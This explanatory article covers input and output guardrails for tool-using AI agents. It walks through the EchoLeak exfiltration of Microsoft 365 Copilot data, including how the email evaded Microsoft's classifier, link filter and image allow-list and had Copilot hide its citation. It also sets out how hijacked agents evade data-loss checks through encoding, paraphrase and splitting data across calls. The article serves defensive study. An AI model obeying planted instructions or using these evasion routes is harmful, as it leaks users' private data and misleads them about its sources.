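# Different guardrail checks for the inputs and outputs of tool-using AI agents

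## What enters and leaves an agent, and what can go wrong in each direction

An AI agent is a language model that calls tools, such as a mail client or a database search, reads what they return, and repeats this until a task is done. Strangers may have written some of the text it reads, and some of its outputs may contain private data or trigger an action such as a payment. Many developers therefore add guardrails, which are checks outside the model that can block, change, flag or escalate its inputs and outputs. A guardrail may be a list of forbidden patterns, a small classifier, a second language model or a fixed rule about addresses. Developers disagree on whether inbound checks, on text going to the model, should differ from outbound checks, on text coming from it. The answer depends on what can go wrong in each direction.

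### One task through the loop

For example, an assistant might handle customers' mail for a small firm. An employee asks it to answer a customer who wrote about a late refund. The agent calls the mail tool, which returns the customer's message. It then requests the customer's file and receives an address, past orders and bank details. Finally, it calls the send tool with a recipient and a text, gets a confirmation, and tells the employee that the answer has been sent. Eight items have entered or left the model: one user message and three tool results came in, and three tool calls and one reply went out.

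These are the four places where a check can sit. *Securing AI agents*, Matsuzaki's article for the monitoring company Datadog, describes the same four as "hook points" in the agent's code.

| Checkpoint | Direction | In the mail task | What a check can examine there |
|---|---|---|---|
| User message | Inbound | The employee's request | The request, together with the developer's own instructions |
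| Tool result | Inbound | The customer's message, the file, the confirmation | Outside text, before the model reads it |
| Tool call | Outbound | Requests to open mail, fetch the file, send the answer | The tool's name and arguments, before anything happens |
| Reply | Outbound | The closing report to the employee | The finished text, with any links and images |

A plain chatbot has only the first and last of these, and some guardrail software still reflects that. According to OpenAI's developer guide *Guardrails and human review*, "input guardrails" run only for the first agent in a chain, and "output guardrails" run only for the agent that produces the final answer. Neither checks what agents send to tools or receive from them in between. Checking that requires guardrails attached to the tools themselves.

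Matsuzaki ran one attack past all four checkpoints. A user asked an agent to summarise an issue on GitHub, the code-hosting site, and the issue contained a line telling the agent to fetch a secret and include it in the answer. Matsuzaki left blocking off so the attack could run to completion. Datadog's checker rated the user's request and the first tool call safe, then flagged the issue text, the call for the secret, the returned secret, and the final answer. Because the attack was blunt and Datadog sells the checker, the test is better evidence about where to place checks than about detection rates. Each of the six evaluations took between 1.46 and 2.16 seconds. At that pace, checking the eight crossings of the mail task would add roughly twelve to seventeen seconds.

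A checkpoint covers only what passes through it, and an agent can act in ways that bypass tool calls. *guardscope* (Toyoda, Leung and U, 2026) lists fifteen paths by which an agent's decisions can take effect, and tool calls through a gateway are only one of them. A command that the agent starts can open its own network connection, and a background process can keep running after the tool call that started it returns. By the paper's analysis, five of the fifteen paths escape every kind of control except one in the operating system's kernel, though the test workload exercised only four paths and the rest is reasoning from the designs. The four checkpoints cover nearly everything that enters and leaves a mail assistant with three fixed tools, but they fall well short of that for a coding agent with a command line.

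### Input and output depend on where one stands

In product documentation, "input" can refer to what leaves the agent and "output" to what enters it. A tool's input is what the agent sends to it, so a "tool-input" check is an outbound check. In Datadog's trace, "GetIssue input" covers the arguments of the agent's call, and "GetIssue output" covers the issue text on its way into the model. Matsuzaki's code for Amazon's guardrail service likewise labels text that is about to enter the model "OUTPUT". NVIDIA's *Guardrail Types*, a documentation page for its NeMo Guardrails library, uses one name, "execution rails", for checks on both a tool's arguments and its results.

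A user's message is an input to the model, but it also leaves the company if an outside vendor hosts the model. If an employee pastes a customer's bank details into a request, the vendor receives them before the model responds. The vendor also receives the customer file that the agent fetches, because the file becomes part of the model's context. It therefore makes sense to check inputs for leaks when the aim is to keep data inside the company. This is why NVIDIA lists masking personal data as a common use of input rails, alongside detecting jailbreaks (prompts meant to get around a model's restrictions).

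### Inbound: who is steering the agent

The US standards agency, NIST (2025), sorts attackers on AI systems by what they can access. Some have "query access", which means they can type to the system directly. Others have "resource control", which means they can alter a document or web page that the system will read later. In the mail task, anyone who knows the firm's address has resource control, without needing a password or an account.

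In prompt injection, an attacker uses that access to plant instructions in content the agent reads, so that the agent does something its user did not ask for. Security writers often call this indirect prompt injection, to distinguish it from direct prompt injection, in which the user is the attacker. NIST points out that the primary user is the victim in many indirect attacks.

Willison (2025), in *The lethal trifecta for AI agents*, recounts coining the term "prompt injection" a few years ago after SQL injection, an older attack in which text typed into a web form runs as a database command. David C, a technical director at the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, argues in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)* that the comparison is misleading. Developers can prevent SQL injection by sending commands and data to the database separately, so that it never treats data as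 a command. A language model has no such separation, because it predicts the next token from all the text so far, whoever wrote it. If a recruiter uses a model to score a CV, and the CV contains hidden text telling the model to approve the candidate, the model receives the recruiter's instructions and the hidden text as the same kind of input. David C calls the model an "inherently confusable deputy", adapting "confused deputy", the security term for a privileged program that a less privileged party tricks into misusing its powers. On this view, prompt injection may never be fully preventable, and developers should put more of their effort into limiting what the system can do.

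Attackers may hijack an agent to steal private data or take unauthorised actions. NIST also describes injections that only disable the system, by giving the model a long, pointless task or telling it that it may not use its search tool. Some inbound attacks contain no instructions, so a filter that looks for instructions will miss them. *The Attack and Defense Landscape of Agentic AI* (Kim, Liu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 128 papers, classifies planted false data as a separate type of attack, for example an attacker's value in a payment field.

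A check on a tool result can use the result's text and, if the developer passes it along, the user's request, but not the agent's next step, because the agent has not taken it yet. This makes checking harder for a mail assistant, because honest customers also send requests ("please send the invoice to my new address"). A request alone does not prove an attack, so the check has to estimate which requests a stranger is entitled to make. Kim and colleagues trace many false alarms of inbound guardrails to this unclear line between acceptable and unacceptable instructions. Inbound guardrails also miss attacks because, as David C notes, an attacker can rephrase a malicious instruction in endless ways.

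How much to distrust a user's message depends on where the agent is deployed. An employee using a firm's internal agent is usually the person the guardrails should protect, but a user on a public website may be an attacker trying to persuade the agent to reveal another customer's file.

### Outbound: what leaves, to whom, and with what effect

An outbound message can go wrong because an outsider planted an instruction and is acting through the agent's access rights, or because the user is dishonest. The model may also have made a mistake without any attacker involved, such as choosing the wrong one of two similar addresses or acting on a fact it invented. An outbound check doesn't need to determine the cause, because it can assess the specific action proposed, including the tool, recipient and attachment.

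Security engineers would call the concern about inputs integrity. For outputs, they would mainly be concerned with confidentiality, along with authority, meaning whether someone entitled to request the action has done so. You can seldom settle either output question by looking at the content alone. For example, a customer's bank details may be appropriate in a letter to that customer, but sending them to anyone else is a breach.

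How well a check can evaluate a proposed tool call depends on what else it receives. Matsuzaki explains that in Amazon's managed agent service, the developer's code runs inside the function that carries out the call. That function receives the tool's name and arguments but not the conversation, so it cannot determine whether fetching a secret makes sense for someone who wanted a summary. A developer who builds the agent loop can pass the whole history to the check, but the added context takes more time and computing to process. Kim and colleagues note that outbound guardrails generally use more of both than inbound ones, since they must wait for the model's output and process more text.

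The main outbound threat is exfiltration, which OpenSSF's *Exfiltration* (2025), a glossary entry, defines by quoting NIST as the "unauthorized transfer of information from a system." Sending mail is the most obvious way to do it, but Willison points out that any tool able to make a web request can also carry stolen data, because the data can be put in the requested address. Loading an image can leak data this way, and so can a link that the user might click. The reply checkpoint therefore matters even when only the employee reads the reply. If the reply contains an image whose address includes the customer's bank details, the employee's browser may send them to the attacker.

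UT Austin's lecture slides *Prompt injection and the lethal trifecta* point out that deleted files can be recovered from a backup, but nothing can restore privacy once data has left. They advise letting sandboxed, reversible work run freely and saving scrutiny for outward actions that cannot be undone. In the mail task, that would mean a light check on the call that opens a message and a strict one on the call that sends it.

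### How an injection becomes a theft

An outsider can steal data through an agent that has access to private data, takes in untrusted content and can communicate externally. Willison calls this combination the "lethal trifecta". Removing any one of the three prevents the theft. The mail assistant, an ordinary office agent, has all three because it can read a customer file, receives a stranger's message and has a send tool.

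The private customer file and the attacker's message come in through the same checkpoint, as separate tool results. A check that examines each on its own may correctly find no instructions in the file and no secrets in the message. But once both are in the model's context, the agent could follow the attacker's instructions and leak the file if it can still send data outside the system.

Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) turns the conditions into a design rule and broadens them. An agent working without supervision should have at most two of three properties in a session: it processes untrustworthy inputs, it can reach sensitive systems or private data, and it can change state or communicate externally. Including state changes extends the rule to harmful actions that leak no data. In Meta's example, a spam message instructs an assistant called Email-Bot to collect the contents of the inbox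 and forward them. An inbound control would let the bot read only mail from trusted senders. An outbound control would let it send mail only to trusted recipients, or only after a person has approved the draft. Meta's remaining option is to give the agent no sensitive data, which removes what the attacker wants but would leave a mail assistant of little use. Meta adds that the rule does not cover an agent's own mistakes, and that a person may approve a warning without reading it.

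Security engineers use source-sink analysis to describe such attacks more generally, and OpenAI's *Designing AI agents to resist prompt injection* (2026) applies it to ChatGPT. An attack needs both a source, which is a way to influence the system, and a sink, which is a capability that becomes dangerous in the wrong context. In one example from the UT Austin slides, a fake delivery notice hides a paragraph telling the agent to delete as many files as it can. The mail is the source and the command line is the sink. Source-sink analysis covers this case, but Willison's conditions for theft do not, because no data leaves.

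### The same checks or different ones

A symmetric design runs the same checks on an agent's inputs and outputs, while an asymmetric design checks each for different things or with different methods.

Inputs and outputs call for different checks because they pose different threats. Input checks look for signs of manipulation, while output checks assess what data is being sent, who will receive it and what effects the action will have. The evidence available for each also differs. A single rule for both directions can also block legitimate work or expose data. If a filter removes bank details from all traffic, the agent can't process a refund, but if it allows them everywhere, the agent can send them to anyone.

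One reason to use the same checks on inputs and outputs is that a single set is easier to maintain. *Persona Guardrail* (2026), a defence framework for agents, uses one language model to classify both, to simplify deployment and keep the interpretation of the agent's proper role consistent. Another reason is that some material can be unwelcome in both directions, such as a password sent to a model vendor in an input or to a stranger in an output. One agent's output may also become another agent's input.

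Products often combine checks shared by both directions with checks specific to one. Persona Guardrail uses the same classifier for inputs and outputs but adds a list of permitted and forbidden responses for outputs. A sample in NVIDIA's *Guardrails Configuration* searches for personal data in both directions but looks for credit card numbers only in inputs.

### Measuring a check and measuring an agent

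Two common measures of a check are its false positive rate, the share of harmless items it blocks, and its miss rate, the share of harmful items it lets through. Two common measures of the agent as a whole are its benign utility, the share of ordinary tasks it completes when nobody is attacking, and the attack success rate, the share of attack attempts that achieve the attacker's goal.

Suppose the mail assistant receives 1,010 tool results in a week, ten of which contain planted instructions. An inbound check blocks 30 of the 1,000 harmless results, a false positive rate of 3 per cent, and misses two of the ten attacks, a miss rate of 20 per cent. Of its 38 alarms, 30 are false. The agent follows the instructions in one of the two missed attacks and ignores the other, so the attack success rate is 10 per cent. If an outbound check had stopped the resulting mail, the attack success rate would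 have been zero, but the inbound miss rate would have been the same. If the agent completes 90 of 100 ordinary tasks without the inbound check and 80 with it, the check lowers benign utility by ten percentage points.

*AgentDojo* (Debenedetti, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) is a widely used test environment built on the two agent-level measures. It has 97 tasks in settings such as office work and banking, and 629 security cases, each pairing a user's task with an attacker's goal. The software determines success by inspecting the state of the simulated accounts and mailboxes. This is safer than asking a language model, which the injection might also fool.

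Small false positive rates matter because most traffic is harmless and an agent may read several tool results in a single task. *Passing the Test You Trained On* (Liu, 2026) tested fifteen injection detectors on tool results from AgentDojo. One of them, PIGuard, gave the harmless message "Password updated." the highest possible score for an injection. At its default setting, it flagged 29.5 per cent of harmless results, enough to stop 59.8 per cent of the tasks. With its threshold set to flag only 1 per cent of harmless results, PIGuard caught 2.1 per cent of the attacks. The best detector, Horizon-Labs, caught 82.2 per cent at the same false positive rate.

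All of these attacks came from public benchmarks. Adaptive attacks, which attackers design or adjust with knowledge of the defence, would probably get through more often, so Liu treats the detection figures as upper limits. Willison scorns guardrail products that advertise catching 95 per cent of attacks, which he calls a failing grade in web security. One reason to agree is that attackers can try repeatedly. If each attempt has an independent 5 per cent chance of passing, an attacker who sends twenty messages has about a 64 per cent chance of getting at least one to the model.

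## EchoLeak: an email that passed both an inbound and an outbound filter

In January 2025, researchers at Aim Labs, Aim Security's research department, found that they could steal a company's private data by sending one email to an employee who used Microsoft 365 Copilot, the AI assistant in Outlook, Word, Teams and Microsoft's other office programs. They named the vulnerability EchoLeak (CVE-2025-32711). The attack was "zero-click", meaning the employee did not have to open the email or click on anything, only keep using Copilot as usual. Microsoft had one inbound check and two outbound checks in place, and the email got past all three.

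### How the email reached the model

Before Copilot answers a question, it searches the employee's mailbox, files and Teams chats and adds relevant passages to the model's context. These passages are inbound content, like tool results. Outsiders without access to a company's Copilot can still send text to a mailbox that it searches.

The attack could work only if Copilot retrieved the email, so Aim Labs had to make retrieval likely. *Breaking down ‘EchoLeak’, the First Zero-Click AI Vulnerability Enabling Data Exfiltration* (Ravia, 2025) describes one long email that repeated its instructions under headings on ordinary office topics, such as onboarding and leave. If the search divides long emails into passages, different questions can match different passages. In Aim Labs' tests, Copilot retrieved the email for questions on various topics.

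The instructions told the model to pick the most sensitive information in its context and put it into a web address on the attacker's server. The context could include the chat history and any internal files that Copilot had just fetched. Copilot could not send mail on its own, as *EchoLeak* (Reddy and Gujral, 2025) points out, so Aim Labs used the reply on the employee's screen to get the information out.

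### What each check looked for

Microsoft's inbound check was a classifier meant to stop "cross-prompt injection attacks", the company's term for prompt injection through outside content, before they reached the model. Microsoft has offered developers a classifier for the same purpose since March 2024, when *Azure AI announces Prompt Shields for Jailbreak and Indirect prompt injection attacks* (Zarfati, 2024) introduced it.

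Aim Labs worded the email as a request to the employee and never mentioned AI, assistants or Copilot, whereas a crude injection addresses the AI and tells it to ignore its earlier instructions. Ravia partly attributes the miss to a shortage of realistic training examples, and more of them might well have helped the classifier catch this email. But Ravia also raises a harder problem, that the instructions made sense as instructions to a person. A classifier that has only the email can't tell whether the recipient or the model will act on it.

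The first outbound check removed links to outside websites from Copilot's replies, to stop stolen data from leaving in a link's address. Copilot writes in Markdown, which the chat window converts into formatted text, links and images. Microsoft's filter recognised the usual Markdown link, in which the address directly follows the link's text, but it didn't remove links whose address appeared elsewhere in the document. With a link alone, the attack still depended on the employee clicking it.

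With an image, the user didn't have to click, because the browser requests the image from its address as soon as the reply appears. Microsoft's filter also covered images, but it had the same gap.

The second outbound check was in the browser. A web page can give the browser a "content security policy", which includes a list of sites from which the browser may load images. Copilot's list had about thirty entries, most of them Microsoft's own services. The attacker's server was not on the list, so the browser blocked requests to it. But some of the listed services would fetch material from any address a visitor supplied. Aim Labs first found one in SharePoint, Microsoft's file-sharing service, but it worked only if the employee accepted an invitation to the attacker's site. Aim Labs then found one in Teams that needed no invitation. The browser requested the image from Teams, which the list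 allowed, and Teams forwarded the request to the attacker with the data in it.

Copilot normally cites the documents it used for an answer, which might have exposed the email afterwards. But the email included a request that its reader not refer to it, for compliance reasons, and Copilot left it out. According to Reddy and Gujral, the employee would have noticed at most what looked like a broken link or image.

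### Separate checks with separate information

Copilot's guardrails already divided the work sensibly, with an inbound check that looked for manipulation and outbound checks that limited where data could go. But each check examined only one surface feature, without any information from the others. The classifier checked the wording of an email, the link filter checked how links were written, and the browser compared a site's name with a list.

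Three facts together would have made the theft easy to recognise: an outside email had entered the context, the URL in the reply came from that email, and the URL contained internal data. No check had access to all three. The classifier ran before there was a reply, the link filter had no information about where a URL came from, and the browser checked only which site it was about to contact. Scanning the reply for private data would not have been enough to identify the theft either, because the employee was entitled to see that data and had asked Copilot for it.

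Ravia calls the underlying fault an "LLM scope violation", in which instructions from an untrusted source cause the model to use trusted data without the user's consent. This resembles the "confused deputy" problem that David C describes. Ravia considers the email's reference to information outside itself the main warning sign and recommends guardrails that detect it. Aim Labs develops such guardrails, so it has a commercial interest in the diagnosis. Legitimate emails also refer to outside information, for example when a customer asks a firm to look up an earlier order, so a filter that relied on this sign alone would raise many false alarms.

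### The fix, and later leaks

Aim Labs reported the flaw privately, and Microsoft finished repairing it on its own servers in May 2025. On 11 June, Microsoft published an advisory that rated the flaw 9.3 out of 10 for severity. In the advisory, which exploitDog's *CVE-2025-32711* (2025) reproduces, Microsoft told customers that they did not need to do anything and that nobody had exploited the flaw. Ravia also reports that Microsoft confirmed the flaw had affected no customers. Data stolen by the final version of the attack would have passed through Teams, so Microsoft may have had logs to search. Reddy and Gujral, working from public accounts, write that Copilot now strips embedded images and the overlooked form of link from outside content as it comes in.

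Other researchers described a one-click attack on Copilot in June 2026 (Taler, 2026, *SearchLeak*). On 3 December 2026, the team behind EchoLeak, by then part of Cato Networks, published three more zero-click attacks, which *ReLeak* (Simonovich, 2026) presents as a sequel to EchoLeak. Each began with an email that the victim did not have to open. The data left through an image address, a saved file link or code, according to *Cato AI Labs details three ReLeak zero-click attacks on Microsoft 365 Copilot* (AIAIAI.FYI, 2026). Microsoft closed the three routes between 17 September and 15 November, and the team knew of no real attacks that used them. *An Unread Email Could Turn Microsoft 365 Copilot Into a Data Thief* (Faisal, 2026) quotes the team as saying that "too little progress has been made" since EchoLeak.

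### Would one change have been enough?

Reddy and Gujral listed eight defences in a table, with the steps of the attack that each should block. They ran no experiments to test these predictions. Four possible changes are easier to assess now, because Microsoft has since built versions of two of them and ReLeak provides a further test.

**A stricter inbound filter.** A better classifier might have caught this email, but an attacker could have reworded it. *MC1422060* (2026), a Microsoft notice to administrators, describes an additional filter in the mail system, where Defender software quarantines emails it identifies as prompt injection before they reach the mailbox. Microsoft turns this filter on by default for customers with its more expensive security plans, and it moved the general release from September to October 2026. A false positive does more harm there than in a chat window, because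 the employee doesn't receive the email unless someone releases it.

Reddy and Gujral also suggest deleting untrusted web addresses from outside text before the model reads it. This would have removed the attacker's address without having to judge the email's wording. But it would also stop Copilot from passing on harmless links, such as one to a supplier's invoice, and an attacker might still disguise an address to get it past the filter.

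**Blocking automatic image loading** would have ended the zero-click version with little inconvenience, since employees could click to see the occasional picture. The attacker could still have used the link and waited for someone to click it. A less drastic option in Reddy and Gujral's table is to load images only through a server that requires its own signature on each address. An address written by the model would lack that signature. Neither measure would have blocked the two ReLeak routes that did not use images.

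**Tighter list of permitted sites.** Removing the Teams service from the list would have blocked the final attack, but the SharePoint route would still have worked against any employee who accepted the invitation. To close both routes, Microsoft would have had to find every listed service that forwards requests, either repair it or give up the images it hosts, and check again as the services changed. Nexo Causal's *ReLeak* (2026) reports that one of the new attacks sent its image request through Bing, which was already on the list that Ravia published in 2025. The list also applies only to what the browser loads automatically, so it would not have stopped an employee from following a link.

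Reddy and Gujral write that EchoLeak "fails by design" if Copilot never uses email from unknown senders to answer questions about internal projects. Yet in their table they mark this measure as failing to stop the zero-click leak, possibly because their version lets outside email back in when the user asks for it, which reopens the image route.

Microsoft has built a stricter version as a data-loss prevention rule, which stops Copilot from citing, summarising or otherwise using any email from an outside domain. According to Microsoft's *MC1301714* (2026), the rule is off by default and has been in preview since June 2026, with general release now planned for June 2027. The rule would have prevented EchoLeak, although Ravia wrote in 2025 that no setting available to administrators could have done so. It would probably have kept out the ReLeak emails too, whichever route they used to send the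 data.

It also has the most drawbacks of the four changes. Office 365 IT Pros' *DLP Prevents Microsoft 365 Copilot from Processing External Email* (2026) describes a test in which Copilot could no longer find a message from Google that was still in the inbox. The rule also applies to old mail, so the same question can get a different answer once the rule takes effect. Even email from a sister company counts as external if it comes from a separate Microsoft 365 account. The article suggests applying the rule only to likely targets, such as executives. The rule would not suit an assistant that answers customers' letters, because it would block the letters the assistant has to answer.

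The rule also has gaps. It identifies outside email by the sender's domain, so it would probably treat a customer's message forwarded by a colleague as internal. It does not cover web pages or shared documents, which can also carry injections. Still, it is the only one of the four changes that does not depend on recognising the attacker's wording or knowing every way data can leave.

### Probabilistic and deterministic defences

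A month after the advisory, Microsoft (2025) described its general approach in *How Microsoft defends against indirect prompt injection attacks*. Microsoft divides defences into probabilistic ones, which make an attack less likely to succeed, and deterministic ones, which can guarantee that a particular attack fails. Most inbound measures are probabilistic, while the main outbound measure is deterministic.

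| Measure | Direction | Kind | What it does |
|---|---|---|---|
| System prompts | Inbound | Probabilistic | Give the model standing instructions that make injection harder |
| Spotlighting | Inbound | Probabilistic | Marks or encodes outside text and tells the model not to obey it |
| Prompt Shields | Inbound | Probabilistic | Classifies text as a likely injection, so the application can block it |
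| Permissions and sensitivity labels | Inbound | Deterministic | Keep chosen files out of Copilot's answers |
| Blocks on known leak routes | Outbound | Deterministic | Stop techniques such as image leaks and certain untrusted links |
| User consent | Outbound | Depends on a person | Requires the user to approve an action, such as sending a draft |

System prompts and Spotlighting rely on the model to follow their instructions, so they are not guardrails in the strict sense. Microsoft prefers deterministic defences where it can build them, but regards deterministic detection of injections as an unsolved research problem. It therefore assumes that some injections will succeed and tries to prevent them from doing damage. A separate Microsoft guide, *Defend against indirect prompt injection attacks*, lists the drawbacks of using many layers, including blocked legitimate actions, delays and more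 work for several teams.

EchoLeak shows that a deterministic check guarantees only what its rule covers. The link filter and the list of permitted image sites were both fixed rules, and there is no sign that either malfunctioned. The filter did not cover one form of link, and the list did not account for what a permitted site might do with a request. Willison described the attack as an extended variant of leaks already seen "in a dozen different products". A rule can also fail to work as documented. Copilot runs code in a closed environment called a sandbox, and AIAIAI.FYI reports that in ReLeak, a block on the sandbox's outbound traffic failed.

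After a failure, a fixed rule can be repaired more reliably than a classifier. Once Microsoft corrects the filter to recognise the form of link it missed, that form stops working for every attacker, however they phrase their email. A classifier retrained on the EchoLeak email might still miss a paraphrase of it. Microsoft says that when a researcher reports a leak, it also looks for variants and tries to block the whole class.

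Requiring user consent would not have helped against EchoLeak. Microsoft says on its Copilot security page that a person must start or approve actions that could send content out, such as sending an email. EchoLeak involved no such action, because the data left when the browser displayed the reply.

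## Data-loss prevention: how companies check outgoing data, and what carries over to agents

Long before they used AI agents, companies checked incoming and outgoing traffic for different things. A mail gateway, the server that a company's email passes through, scans incoming messages for malware, forged senders and links to phishing pages. It scans outgoing messages for customer records, card numbers and confidential documents. Web gateways similarly use different checks for downloads and uploads. Checking outgoing data in this way is called data-loss prevention (DLP). Washington University in St. Louis' *Data Loss Prevention (DLP)*, crediting NIST, defines it as programs that "detect and prevent the unauthorized use and transmission of sensitive data".

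Outgoing checks differ from incoming ones largely because they look for unauthorized transfers. Malware is harmful whoever receives it, so a gateway can assess an arriving file on its own. Customer records may go to some recipients but not others, so the gateway has to assess the whole transfer, including who will receive the data. The company also has more information about outgoing material, because it can compare messages with lists of its own customers and contracts, whereas it can't list malware that attackers haven't written yet.

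This works only if the company knows what sensitive data it has. *Data Loss Prevention* (Liu and Kuhn, 2010), an article on NIST's website, advised organisations to find out what sensitive data they hold and how they control it. Such data can sit unnoticed for years. *Data Quality in RVL-CDIP* (Larson and Leach, 2026) audited 400,000 scanned documents that AI researchers have used as a benchmark since 2015, and found sensitive personal data in 15,956 of them, including 2,342 US Social Security numbers.

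### How DLP software recognises data

**Patterns** describe the shape of data, such as the sixteen digits of a card number in groups of four. Many order and tracking numbers have the same shape, so the software also applies the checksum built into card numbers. Starting from the right, it doubles every second digit, subtracts nine from any result above nine, and adds up all the digits. The total must be a multiple of ten. The test number 4111 1111 1111 1111 gives 30 and passes. If the last digit is 2, the total is 31 and the number fails. One in ten random sixteen-digit numbers passes, so a shop that sends out 50,000 random tracking numbers of that length a day would still get about 5,000 false matches.

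To reduce false alarms, data-loss prevention software looks for words such as "card" or "payment" near a match. Presidio, an open-source detection toolkit originally developed by Microsoft, combines several such signals. According to *Hardening x402* (2026), Presidio scores a pattern match at 0.85 or 1.0, depending on the checksum, and uses a language-processing model to find names. The user sets a minimum score. The scores are rough weights, so 0.85 does not mean that a match has an 85 per cent chance of being right.

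**Exact matching** checks outgoing messages against the company's own records. The company runs each value in its customer table through a hash function, which turns it into a code that is hard to reverse, and gives the DLP software only the codes. The software hashes the values in each outgoing message and looks for the same codes, so it can flag a real customer's account number and ignore an invented one. Companies usually require matches on two fields from the same record, such as a surname and an account number, because a surname alone matches too often. They also need to mix a secret key into the hash. Otherwise, a thief who obtained the codes could recover a nine-digit number by trying all one billion possible values.

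**Document fingerprints** apply the same idea to longer texts. The software hashes overlapping runs of words from a contract, for example, and measures how many of them recur in an outgoing message. It can recognise a paragraph copied into a new file, but not one that has been thoroughly reworded.

**Trained classifiers** learn from examples and can find names and addresses, which have no fixed format. With **sensitivity labels**, an employee or an automatic rule marks a file "Confidential", and the DLP software acts on the mark without inspecting the content. This works however the file is worded, but it misses unlabelled files.

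### How often detectors are wrong

Researchers usually report a detector's recall, the share of sensitive items it finds, and its precision, the share of its alarms that are correct. A recall of 90 per cent is a miss rate of 10 per cent.

*SecretSifter* (Gorijala, 2026) compared ten systems on 198 credentials and related values that live websites had sent to visitors' browsers. Gorijala's own tool had the best combined score. All 198 values came from one security assignment, and 40 are identifiers that are not secret on their own. *Model Card for OpenAI Privacy Filter* (De Bourcy, Ghalebikesabi and colleagues, 2026) tested a small classifier that marks personal data and credentials in text. *Utility-Preserving De-Identification for Math Tutoring* (2026) tested Presidio on maths lessons.

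| Detector | Test material | Recall | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| SecretSifter | Values exposed by live websites | 79.8% | 86.8% |
| Privacy Filter | Credentials in program code | 96.5% | 75.0% |
| Privacy Filter | Personal data in synthetic text | 98.1% | 96.8% |
| Presidio | Maths tutoring sessions | 74.7% | 25.4% |

Three of every four alarms in the maths lessons were false, because Presidio flagged ordinary numbers as identifiers. Its accuracy depends as much on the type of data as on the type of text. Presidio made no errors on email addresses in two datasets in *Reconstruction of Personally Identifiable Information from Proprietary Data in Supervised Fine-Tuned Models* (2026), but its precision and recall for locations were between 52 and 62 per cent.

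A pattern can also fail because of the characters around the data. In *Boundary-Mutation Testing for Pattern-Based Secret Detection*, Mishra (2026) generated credentials from scanners' own rules and placed them in different surroundings. Mishra's open-source scanner detected at least 99.76 per cent in ten kinds of surroundings, but only 52.33 per cent when the credential ended in a hyphen. Five rules mishandled the boundary between the credential and the next character. Mishra repaired them, but only after a plausible first attempt made two rules fail completely on a case they used to handle, so repairs need testing too.

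### Rare leaks and many false alarms

Suppose a company sends 1,000,000 messages, 100 of which leak something. A check with 90 per cent recall and a 1 per cent false positive rate catches 90 leaks and misses ten. It also flags 9,999 of the 999,900 harmless messages, so only about one in 112 of its 10,089 alarms is real. At two minutes per alarm, staff would need about 336 hours to review them.

If a researcher tested the same check on equal numbers of leaks and harmless messages, its precision would be about 99 per cent. A published precision figure is therefore a poor guide to precision on a company's real traffic, where leaks are much rarer than in most test sets.

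Cutting the false positive rate to 0.1 per cent would leave about 1,000 false alarms. If recall stayed at 90 per cent, one alarm in twelve would be real. In *Broad and Efficient PII Detection with Unified Labels*, Hsu and Berlin (2026) measured how much detectors find under that limit. They set each detector's threshold so that each category of data caused false alarms on at most 0.1 per cent of 100,000 real chatbot conversations. Their own model, built at Cisco, found 97.6 per cent of the card numbers in one benchmark, while two larger models found 68.5 and 56.8 per cent. But the limit applies to each of twelve categories separately, so a company that turned on all twelve could get false alarms on up to 1.2 per cent of conversations, slightly more than in the example above.

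Recall also depends on which data the test labels as sensitive. Hsu and Berlin's model found 92.3 per cent of Social Security numbers when scored against their own labels, but 23.7 per cent when the same output was scored against the benchmark's original labels. The original labels included many numbers with no nearby text to identify them. Two language models judged a sample of disagreements between the two sets of labels and agreed with Hsu and Berlin's about 70 per cent of the time, so neither figure is clearly right.

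When a company checks outgoing data, a false alarm may only add an entry to a reviewer's queue, but a guardrail that wrongly blocks an agent's tool call can stop the whole task. With an assumed false positive rate of 1 per cent and independent errors, an agent that makes twenty outgoing calls per task would have at least one wrongly blocked in about 18 per cent of tasks.

### What works on tool calls, and what an agent can get past

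Patterns that detect card numbers and access keys work on tool calls much as they do on emails, as long as the agent copies the data unchanged. Before an agent's payment goes out, *Hardening x402* uses Presidio this way to filter the descriptive data attached to it. Labels also work when an agent opens a file, because they are still attached at that point.

Destination rules may be easier to apply to agents than to people, because the recipient in a tool call is usually a separate argument. Software can compare it with a list of permitted addresses without interpreting the message. Rewording the data does not get past such a list, but the list can still fail, as it did in EchoLeak.

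The methods that examine content are less suited to agents. An employee who leaks data by mistake usually attaches the wrong file or pastes the wrong rows, and exact matching and fingerprints work well on such copies. A language model, however, normally writes new text. If a customer's file says "balance £4,120, payment plan refused", the mail assistant might write that the customer owes a little over four thousand pounds and won't pay in instalments. That sentence has no recognisable format, and neither its values nor its word sequences match the record.

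A guardrail that uses a language model can recognise some paraphrases, but paraphrasing was still the main way to get past the content checker in *Confuse the Model, Control the Flow* (2026). The checker could also block harmless text that named a protected record without revealing its contents. The whole defence increased the agent's running time by 37 per cent.

Tool arguments are also harder to check because they often contain a bare value without surrounding text. In OpenAI's tests, Privacy Filter found 91.9 per cent of phone numbers when the preceding text identified them, but 31.8 per cent when they appeared alone. For passwords and other secrets, the share it found fell from 70.8 to 36.1 per cent.

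An agent can also disguise data if an attacker instructs it to. In Base64, a common way to write data as plain letters and digits, "4111" becomes "NDExMQ==", which no card-number pattern will match unless the software decodes it first. Privacy Filter also missed many simpler disguises, with recall of 63.1 per cent for data with unusual spacing and 67.4 per cent for digits written as words. In *REDACT* (2026), a multilingual benchmark, Presidio found 7 per cent of disguised identifiers and 2 per cent of those that appeared only in part. Dishonest employees could always use these tricks, but a hijacked agent can use them without any skill or motive of its own because it is following the attacker's instructions.

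Partial data is especially hard to detect when an agent makes many calls. The agent could send a card number in four messages of four digits each, so that no message contains the full number. *Confuse the Model, Control the Flow* describes the same attack with a protected fact spread over several harmless-looking writes. To catch it, a guardrail would have to store earlier calls and examine them together, including calls to different tools.

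Finally, a label applies to a file rather than to the information in it. Once the agent reads the file, the file's text is in the model's context alongside everything else, and an email the model then writes has no label unless the software copies one over. Similarly, Microsoft says that an AI app can use a password-protected document if the user already has it open in that app, but that whatever the app creates from it does not inherit the password.

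### Why companies also put DLP on the model's input

A company can detect sensitive data more reliably on its way into the model than on its way out, because the model may paraphrase or encode the data or drop its label. Before the model receives the data, a card number is still in its usual format and a confidential file still has its label. An inbound check is also the only kind that can stop data from reaching an outside model vendor.

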